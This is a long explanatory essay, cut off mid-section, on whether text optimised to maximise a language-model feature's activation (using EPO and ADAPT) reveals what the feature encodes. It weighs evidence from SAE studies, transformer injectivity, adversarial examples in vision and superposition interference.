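# Does Text Optimised to Activate a Feature Reveal What the Feature Encodes?

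## What it means to search for text that activates a feature

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One method is to pick a single component of a model and look for text that makes it respond strongly. Researchers can take the text from an existing collection, or they can have a search program build it by replacing word fragments one at a time and keeping the replacements that strengthen the response. Text built this way can produce a stronger response than any text in the collection, but it is often gibberish made of word fragments, punctuation and stray code.

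Researchers disagree about what such a string shows. Some hold that it is evidence of what the component encodes (the feature reading). Others hold that the search has found a response that natural text never triggers, so the string is weak evidence of what the component encodes (the exploit reading). A third group accepts optimised text as evidence only when it reads like language. Researchers had the same disagreement earlier about images optimised to activate parts of vision models.

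### Tokens, activations and features

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, stored as a row of the embedding matrix, and the model passes the vectors for the text's tokens through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at every layer and token position are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token position.

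A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer. A direction is a pattern across many activations, written as a vector v. A text activates a direction to the degree that the text's activation vector x points the same way, usually measured by the dot product v·x. "Feature" here means whichever unit is under study, whether or not it has a meaning.

Neurons turn out to be awkward units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a model has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. To undo the mixing, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation vector from a few parts at a time:

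x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly part i is present. That strength is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training penalises the network for using many parts at once. The main run extracted 4,096 of these parts, called SAE latents, from a layer of 512 neurons.

Researchers usually find out what a latent responds to by running the model over a large corpus and keeping the passages that activate the latent most strongly, called its dataset examples. One of the latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. In this case, at least, strong responses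 are much easier to interpret than weak ones.

A corpus contains only what people happened to write, though, and if two things always occur together in it, scanning it can't show which of them the feature responds to. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) also point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that a scan takes as much computation for one feature as for thousands, so a search takes less when studying only a few.

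### From pixels to tokens

Feature visualisation means synthesising an input that strongly activates a feature, in order to learn what the feature responds to. This is fairly simple with images. The program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the activation would change with each pixel, then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. Text can't be adjusted in small steps like this, because there is nothing halfway between the tokens "green" and "red".

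Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, got around this by optimising a weighted blend of words and gradually forcing the blend to settle on single words. On a small model trained on image captions, the resulting five-word strings activated neurons more strongly than strings found by searching a corpus. For one neuron, the best corpus string was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing. The optimised string was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which also suggests motorbikes. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same method to BERT, a much more complex model, and it worked for some neurons but not others. In one case they traced, the weight on the most activating word fell almost to zero before the blend settled.

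*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) dropped the requirement that the input consist of words. The resulting vectors activated BERT's neurons to an average of 42.5, against 1.28 for the best real word. But the closest word to such a vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to it, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" and "unit" have a similarity of 0.15 in BERT. An interpreter cannot read an input like that, and the methods that followed search over tokens.

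### The search, step by step

Let t be a text of n tokens and f(t) the activation of the chosen feature on it. The simplest version of the task is to find the t with the largest f(t). Trying every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁴ texts of twelve tokens.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains a change of notation that makes the problem manageable. Looking up token number i in the embedding matrix gives the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in place i. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so one backward pass through the model can estimate how f would change if any given token in the vocabulary were placed at any given position in the text.

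Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the algorithm of Thompson and colleagues, uses these estimates as follows.

1. Start with eight random texts of twelve tokens each.
2. For each text, compute the gradient and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text. Every variant replaces one token, at a random position, with one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on all 256 variants, measure their actual scores, keep the best and return to step 2.

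After 300 rounds the program has tested 76,800 variants, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

Step 4 needs a forward pass because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping a token is a large one. Cardoso and colleagues found that the shortlisted swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks, so a higher-ranked token was hardly more likely to help. The largest gains, however, came disproportionately from the top ranks. The shortlist is therefore a noisy filter, useful mainly for the occasional large increase in activation.

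These searches also get stuck. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on one neuron of Pythia-12B from different random starts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. To address this, EPO discards all but one of its texts every thirty rounds and rebuilds the population. ADAPT, from Cardoso and colleagues, instead starts with texts built from the model's own likely continuations. It keeps several groups of texts separate so that one cannot crowd out the others, and it mixes gradient-guided token swaps with swaps to tokens that the model assigns high probability. ADAPT reached a higher activation than a plain gradient-guided search on 70% of 486 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B.

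Some features have much larger activations than others, so Cardoso and colleagues report an activation ratio, which is the optimised text's activation divided by that of the strongest dataset example. A ratio above 1 means that the search found text that activates the feature more strongly than anything in the scanned corpus. A ratio below 1 is harder to interpret, because the search may simply have failed.

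Nothing so far favours readable text. EPO adds a fluency penalty, a term that lowers the score of text a language model finds improbable:

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

Here m(t≤ᵢ) is the model's prediction after the first i tokens, and H is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. The average of H over the text is its cross-entropy. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. The weight λ sets how heavily improbable text is penalised, in units of activation. No one value suits every feature, so EPO selects texts for eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and returns a range of trade-offs between activation and fluency instead of a single best text. Whether more fluent text is also more trustworthy evidence of what a feature encodes is disputed separately.

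### An example: the output token "dog"

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B with a target whose meaning everyone knows in advance, the prediction that the next token is "dog". The score is the model's raw output value (logit) for "dog" minus the value for its strongest rival, so any positive score makes "dog" the top prediction. The program rejects texts that contain the string "dog", because otherwise it often just repeats the word. Two runs produced these texts:

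| Score | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` |
| 0.97 | 91 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` |
| 1.13 | 94 | `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` |
| 3.24 | 208 | `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` |
| 3.59 | 341 | `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` |
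| 4.62 | 18,840 | `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` |

For comparison, twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large corpus of ordinary text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The average corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and two standard deviations above it to 365. Thompson and colleagues treat any text with a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as within the ordinary range. The first five texts meet that standard, though they read oddly, and they account for most of the increase in score, from −1.58 to 3.59. Over the last 1.03 points of score, the perplexity increases 55-fold.

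The table also shows how λ affects the ranking. The formula ranks the second text highest when λ is 10, the fourth when λ is 1, and the sixth when λ is 0.1. The last text ranks highest only when λ is below about 0.05.

A reader who did not know the target could guess it from the word "canine", which remains even in the last row, but could learn nothing from "Bh triv". When a feature's meaning is unknown, the string alone does not show which of its tokens matter. Thompson and colleagues partly address this for several neurons by replacing each token in turn with 32 alternatives and recording how far the activation drops.

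### One number or a whole vector

Maximising a feature's activation constrains one number. In a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, fixing v·x leaves the other 5,119 free, so two texts with the same score can put the model into very different states. There is a further looseness, visible in the way De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, write the activation of an SAE latent:

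a = ReLU(cos(v, x) · |v| · |x| + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and |v| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors. A text can therefore raise the activation by turning x towards v, or by making x longer while it still points mostly in another direction.

Finding text that strongly activates a direction does not show that the direction means anything. Thompson and colleagues drew fifty random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and searched for text that aligned with them. Without a limit on perplexity, EPO reached higher alignment than the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. With cross-entropy held below 6, the best Pile passages had slightly higher alignment than EPO's text.

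The alternative is to match a whole activation vector, typically one that the model computed on some real text. This search has a natural end point, a distance of zero, where every component of the vector matches. Bäuerle and Wexler saved BERT's activations for a sentence at a given layer, then started from random words and searched for text that reproduced them. This worked comparatively well, whereas maximising single neurons had not. Activations from early layers were easier to reproduce completely. In some layers, the search returned "interests" in place of "duties" and "venues" in place of "sites".

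De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write text for any given direction and rewarded it for the cosine between that direction and the text's activations. Using the cosine removes the effect of vector length. On 400 held-out passages, with the average activation subtracted first, the best of 64 attempts reached a cosine of 0.87, while the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. At a cosine of 0.87, the activation vector still has a component perpendicular to the target that is about half as long as the whole vector. They caution that high alignment does not rule out an incorrect account of what a direction means. There may also be no text that exactly matches the target when it is a latent's direction rather than an activation observed on real text.

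Matching the whole vector also does not show what a particular feature responds to, as maximising does, because the matching text reproduces everything in the vector at once, including topic, grammar and position.

### Why unique matches do not make near matches informative

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard decoder-only transformers, which predict text from left to right, are almost surely injective, meaning that two different texts never produce the same activation vector at the last token. This result seems at first to settle the matter in favour of matching.

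The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token vectors of any two different texts as a function of the model's parameters. A transformer's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is too, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by giving one parameter setting where the distance is positive. Random initialisation lands in the zero-volume set with probability zero, and they show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps cannot move the model into it. They also compared 100,000 real prompts pairwise, about 5 billion comparisons per model, and found no collisions. Rounding can weaken the guarantee in practice. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found a small number of collisions when activations were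 cut to 4 bits, and also found that the pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart moved closer together as contexts grew longer.

So an exact match identifies its text. But the theorem guarantees only that two different texts have different activations. It does not establish which activations are close together, so a sentence's activation could be closer to that of a meaningless string than to that of a paraphrase. The theorem also holds for a model with random parameters, which has learned nothing about language, so it cannot be what makes closeness a sign of shared meaning.

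The theorem does not help with a search that maximises a single number. A 32-bit number can take at most about 4.3 billion values, but there are more than 10⁵⁴ twelve-token texts, so enormous numbers of them must have exactly the same score.

How exactly text can be recovered from activations depends on the search method and on how many positions' activations are available. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed twenty-token prompts perfectly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, but their algorithm needs the activations at every position because it recovers the prompt one token at a time. On the same task, a gradient-guided search for an approximate prompt recovered none. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information? (2025)* reports that trained decoders given Llama 3 activations from all positions scored about 95 on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of word overlap. With a single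 activation vector they scored between 6 and 13, though the decoded text was often similar in meaning to the original.

Near matches can still be informative if someone examines enough of them. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) define the content of an activation as whatever is common to all the inputs that produce a similar activation. In a small model trained to count letters, they looked at an activation computed on a string with three g's. Before a certain processing step, some strings with four g's produced activations closer to it than some strings with three did. After the step, only strings with three g's remained within the chosen distance. This is good evidence that the step makes the count more precise, and a single near match would not have shown it. The results depend on the distance measure and the cut-off, and Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that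 they could read coherent concepts from the results. The results also depend on which inputs count as valid. The sampler learned from valid strings for the task, so it was unlikely to produce the equivalent of gibberish.

### Three senses of "encodes"

Much of the disagreement over optimised text comes from different meanings of "encodes". To say that a feature encodes something may be a claim about detection, that in natural text the feature fires when that thing is present and not when it is absent. The percentages for the Arabic-script latent support this kind of claim. The statement may instead be about the feature's activation on every string of tokens the model could receive, nearly all of which nobody will ever write. Or it may be about what changes in the model's later computation and output when the feature is active.

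What a feature detects can differ from its effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE latent could reflect structure in the training data without playing any part in how the network works, so they tested effects separately. Setting the Arabic-script latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and the latent's output weights showed that activating it makes Arabic-script tokens more likely. Detection and effect therefore agree in this case. Under their criterion, a good account of when a feature fires must make sense on a diverse dataset, which may include synthetic and off-distribution inputs, so the criterion covers both detection and full response to some extent.

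Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on a neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e." in ordinary text. The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and stacked phrases such as "ie for example", and at the same cross-entropy as typical text it reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above the corpus maximum. Nearly every trigger above an activation of 5 had to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts activated the neuron below that level. The stacked phrases are correct as a description of the neuron's full response, but the feature reading and the exploit reading differ on whether they also reveal what the neuron detects in text that people write. Activation measurements alone cannot show how the neuron affects later layers.

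## The case that optimised text shows what a feature computes

The argument that optimised inputs show what a feature computes began with images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued that optimising an image to activate a neuron separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause, which images chosen from a dataset may not do. For example, aeroplanes in photographs usually have blue sky behind them, so if a neuron's strongest dataset examples all show aeroplanes, it might respond to the aeroplane, the blue or both. A search that starts from noise adds blue only if blue raises the activation.

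The same logic applies to text, because each token swap in EPO is an experiment. The program changes one token, leaves the other eleven alone and measures the activation again. If the activation rises, the swap caused the rise, at least in that context. But some tokens in the finished string may not contribute to the activation, because they are left over from the random start or were chosen only to reduce the fluency penalty.

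Optimising images can help identify what a neuron in an image classifier responds to, but the main risk is that a single image suggests the wrong answer. For one neuron, the first optimised image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

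Olah and colleagues limited the causal argument to some of the images a search can find. Without constraints, their searches produced noise and fine repeating patterns, which they compared to an optical illusion and linked to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They constrained the search to address this, but acknowledged that the more realistic a constraint makes the image, the greater the risk that misleading correlations come back. Optimised images have also helped people less than the causal argument would suggest. In the experiments of *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants judged which of two patches, when covered, changed a neuron's activation more. Those shown optimised images were right 68% of the time, which was not substantially better than those shown dataset examples.

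### What a corpus leaves open

Another weakness of dataset examples is that they depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences in each of four corpora that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked at only one corpus would have found a clear interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

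Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, which nobody expects to have a meaning.

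Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences have similar activations and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Some relationships did hold across all four corpora. When the researchers sorted sentences into fifths by activation, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single corpus. It did so in all four for 1.9% of pairs, far more than expected by chance.

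A search over tokens does not depend on which topics a corpus covers, and Thompson and colleagues cite the BERT result as a reason to look beyond training text. They also cite it as a warning that the inputs that activate a feature most strongly may be unlike those that usually activate it. This warning limits how much the result supports the feature reading. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test optimisation, and they recommend using several corpora as the remedy. Random directions are a problem for both methods, because EPO can also find text that aligns strongly with a direction nobody has reason to think meaningful.

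### Patterns that people cannot see

Olah and colleagues regarded the noisy images as a problem to overcome, and a defender of the feature reading still has to explain why an input that means nothing to a person could reveal what a model has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave that explanation for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

By a feature they mean any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks, whether or not a single unit in the network computes it. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

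E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to the image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a change too small for a person to notice can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so Ilyas and colleagues expected classifiers to learn many non-robust features.

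To find out, they trained a classifier on ordinary photographs. For each training photograph, they then chose a target class, altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A person looking at the new training set might see an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

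| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labelled "cat" in training, a classifier that learns from what people see will call dogs cats and do worse than guessing on the test. The classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mainly from the alterations, and what it learned from them must also occur in ordinary photographs.

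Another of their experiments resembles the search for text that matches a whole activation vector. They adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until its activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer matched those of a target photograph. The result still looked more like the starting photograph than the target. Even so, a new classifier trained on such images, each given its target's label, classified ordinary photographs well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 and got 81.5% accuracy, against 94.1% with ordinary training.

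If the same holds for text, a string that looks like gibberish to people may still be meaningful to the model. Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that methods which force explanations to look natural hide predictive features that the model uses. A fluency penalty is one such method, so by their argument it can remove evidence along with noise.

### What later work made of the result

The main finding has held up. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random target classes and 33.4% with fixed ones. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used the random version on five sets of medical images and beat chance on all of them, reaching 59% on one set where chance was 11%. When they corrupted the test images, for example by blurring them or changing the contrast, accuracy fell to slightly above chance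 on four of the five sets. The patterns were real but informative mainly about images like those in the training set.

Some of the accuracy in the random version is less surprising, because the small alterations evidently strengthened some robust features as well. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear model on the altered images using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. With fixed target classes, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so robust features do not appear to have contributed to the 43.7%.

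*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) added a more serious qualification. Nakkiran designed alterations to fool one classifier without changing the predictions of ten similar ones. They fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled a new one 52.1% of the time. A new classifier trained on Nakkiran's alterations learned nothing useful, with 2.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on standard alterations of the same size. Whether an alteration counts as a feature or a bug therefore depends on how the search found it. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), explaining that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs.

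Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by checking whether an alteration that fools one classifier also affects four others trained in the same way. Among successful alterations that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 64% had little effect on the other four. When the limit was 8/255, the figure fell to 0.2%. When the standard search could make large enough changes, it mostly found patterns that several networks share.

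In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels. They extracted the patterns from ordinary classifiers and trained new networks on them in four ways, three of them without labels. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the non-robust patterns gave 31% of the accuracy of ordinary images, while robust patterns never gave less than 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) likewise reports that they are generally seen as "spurious shortcuts". Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token rather than from labels, so the result for classifiers may not carry over to them. However, Li and colleagues tested whether patterns transfer from one kind of training to another, and a network trained without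 labels could have non-robust patterns of its own.

The vision work shows that an unreadable input can contain something a model has learned, but it does not show that a given unreadable string does. The altered photographs also differed only imperceptibly from something in the training set, while a string such as "canine reading Bh triv" is not close to any ordinary sentence.

### Changing the network instead of the search

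If noisy visualisations reflect what a network responds to, a network that responds to different things should give different pictures. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this with adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). At each training step, a program finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image. This discourages it from using non-robust features.

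They then maximised individual activations in the second-to-last layer, starting from noise or random photographs, with no constraint to make the result look natural. For an ordinary network, the images looked meaningless and often much like the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the images showed recognisable things, and maximising the same activation from different starting points produced the same concept. The test photographs with the highest values of that activation also showed the concept, so the two methods agreed in this case.

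Engstrom and colleagues think adversarial training is a better way to get readable visualisations than constraining the search. When a constraint makes images look natural, it is hard to know how much comes from the model and how much from the constraint. On the feature reading, their result means that unconstrained search is faithful for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and that ordinary networks respond to things people can't recognise. The result is equally compatible with the exploit reading, on which adversarial training removes the responses that a search would otherwise exploit.

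The clear pictures also don't show what an ordinary network's features respond to, because adversarial training produces a different network. Mouton and colleagues found that this training lowered accuracy on images of tissue from 88.6% to 76.1%, and raised accuracy on corrupted versions of those images from 24.9% to 45.8%. The adversarially trained network did not use some patterns that the ordinary one used.

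### The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B

The most complete evidence that optimised text shows what a feature computes comes from neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B (L10.N5), which responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues compared sixty EPO runs with the 64 strongest dataset examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The runs tested about 4.6 million twelve-token texts, or 55 million tokens, roughly a ninth as many as the scan. The runs still found higher activations, although the same scan could have found the strongest examples for every neuron in the model.

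Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples would have supplied many of the same insights, but the search also found rarer triggers, including "exmaple", "Exsample", "For exampl," and the Spanish word "ejemplo". The model receives a misspelt word as different tokens from the correct spelling, so the neuron cannot depend on one particular token. People sometimes write "exmaple", so anyone with a larger corpus could test the prediction that the neuron responds to it in natural text.

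Thompson and colleagues infer from the stacked phrases that the neuron checks for several phrases and responds more strongly when more than one is present. They describe "example f.ie." as most likely an adversarial attack on the circuitry that responds to "example" and "i.e.", and they value it because a successful attack reveals something about the mechanism it targets. This is perhaps the best answer to the complaint that optimised strings are merely exploits.

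Their published texts support the inference about stacking less clearly than one might expect:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| `priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if` | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| `Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example` | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| `Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie.` | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| `arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example` | 8.85 | 7.25 |
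| `Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example` | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| `following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,` | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The two highest activations come from texts that end in a single ordinary phrase. The second and fifth texts both end in "so for example", but the fifth scores 2.79 higher, so the difference must come from the words before the phrase, which are unreadable. Perhaps the neuron also responds to talk of numbers and quantities ("percent" or "percentage" appears in three of the fourteen texts that Thompson and colleagues list), or the odd context raises the activation for reasons unrelated to examples. It would help to compare many contexts with the same final phrase, and to add a second phrase while keeping the context fixed.

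The success also depended on running EPO more than once. The highest activation varied widely between runs, from 0 to 8.6 among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, so someone who ran EPO once could have found no readable trigger. Many unrelated texts also produce activations up to 5, so "responds to phrases about examples" describes only the upper part of the neuron's range.

For neuron 1000 in layer 3 (L3.N1000), even the strongest activations were hard to interpret. EPO again exceeded the best dataset example's activation of 4.6. The strongest texts contained words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", but also list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending" had a strong effect of its own. Thompson and colleagues found no single description that fitted all of these, and concluded that the search gave only a little evidence about the neuron's function.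 Optimised text can therefore activate a neuron more strongly than any dataset example without revealing what the neuron encodes.

### From a strong response to a meaning

We need a further premise to infer what a feature means from a string that activates it, and which premise we need depends on what we mean by "encodes".

If a feature's meaning is what it detects, a claim about that meaning is a claim about P(C | f(t) > τ), the probability that the concept C is present in a natural text t when the activation exceeds some threshold τ. An optimised string gives the value of f at one point, which almost never occurs in natural text. The string can suggest a candidate for C, but only natural text can confirm it. Olah and colleagues settled on fur this way. L10.N5 is likewise persuasive because its dataset examples also contain phrases about examples, whereas L3.N1000 has no candidate concept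 to confirm.

Researchers could adapt the design of Ilyas and colleagues to test optimised strings that nobody can read. They would train a new model to recognise which feature each string activates, then see whether it can also pick out the natural passages that activate those features. If it can, the strings and the passages have something in common, even if no person can say what. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new model might not have learned enough.

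The inference is safest when "encodes" refers to the feature's activation on every possible string. L10.N5 reaches 10.16 on the last text in the table, and a complete account of the neuron has to include that. But a maximum describes only one end of the range. The claim that nearly everything above 5 has to do with examples generalises from sixty runs, and because the searches so often get stuck, they may have missed other triggers. This sense of "encodes" also leaves little to dispute, because even a response that counts as an accident on the exploit reading is part of what the neuron computes.

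Optimised text gives the least support to claims about how a feature affects the model's output. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on neuron 2 in layer 12 and published seven texts from the run, from "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" to "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un". All seven contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un". This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from seven independent texts, because EPO regularly rebuilds its whole population from a single text. Still, an English reader would finish the phrase as "unscathed". The neuron might detect the words that have already appeared, help the model predict "scathed" as the next token, or do both. Deciding between these would require changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect on the prediction.

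## The case that optimised text exploits the model

On the exploit reading, the tokens in an optimised string do cause the activation, but they may do so by a route that natural text never takes. A feature might fire on natural text only when a certain concept is present, and also fire on strange strings unrelated to that concept, because nothing in training prevented it. A search for the highest activation would find those strings, and anyone who interpreted the feature from them would get it wrong.

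Such responses could arise from superposition. When feature directions overlap, many unrelated features can together produce the activation that usually comes from a single concept. Even without superposition, two functions can reach their maximum at the same input and differ almost everywhere else.

### How unrelated features add up to a concept

Suppose a model represents a concept along a unit vector v. If the concept is present at strength 8 and nothing else is active, the activation vector x is 8v, so v·x = 8.

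Now suppose the concept is absent from the text, and twenty unrelated features are active at strength 4. Their directions are at right angles to one another, but each overlaps v slightly, with a dot product of 0.1. Each feature adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to v·x, so together they add 8, which gives the same activation as before.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the general case as

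vⱼ·x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j itself and the sum, over all the other features, is the interference. Some overlap is unavoidable in a language model. Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 output tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for those tokens cannot all be at right angles.

The angle between x and v seems to offer a way to detect interference. The twenty features give x a length of 4 × √20, or about 17.9, so its cosine with v is only 0.45. But ordinary text also activates many features at once, which lowers the cosine even when the concept is present:

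| What is active | v·x | Length of x | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept at strength 8, alone | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| The concept at strength 8, plus features at right angles to v with a combined length of 16 | 8 | 17.9 | 0.45 |
| Twenty unrelated features at strength 4, each overlapping v by 0.1 | 8 | 17.9 | 0.45 |
| A hundred unrelated features at strength 0.8, each overlapping v by 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

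In the last row x is exactly 8v. No measurement of that vector could show that the concept was absent.

Natural text rarely produces this much interference, partly because overlaps can be negative. If each of the twenty overlaps were equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a total of around 1.8 or −1.8. All twenty would be positive about one time in a million. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a model can learn to remove small amounts of interference by subtracting a constant. Subtracting 3 and setting negative results to zero would turn an activation of 1.8 into 0, but an activation of 8 would become 5, whether it came from the concept or from the twenty features.

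A search keeps whatever raises the activation, so it favours interference with a positive sign. Training also gives it an advantage. Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, point out that a model has to cope with interference between features that occur together in its training data, because that interference causes errors. Combinations that never occur in the training data cause no errors during training, so training does little to penalise them. They found that a small classifier of handwritten digits could label an image combining features of a 3 and a 0 as a 5.

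They also warn that a result in a tiny network may not carry over to a large one. One reason is that two random directions in Pythia-12B's 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by only about 0.014. At that rate, it would take about 143 features at strength 4 to reach 8. A search can favour the features that overlap most. Among 100,000 random directions, the forty with the largest overlaps average about 0.05, so forty features at strength 4 would be enough. But it is an open question whether a twelve-token string can activate forty particular features that strongly at one token position. Learned directions are also not random, and some pairs probably overlap much more than this.

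### Interference in adversarial images

The best evidence that searches exploit interference comes from networks small enough to control. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in an input, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The right answer came from a simple sum, so they could recompute it after altering the input, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the right answer stayed the same.

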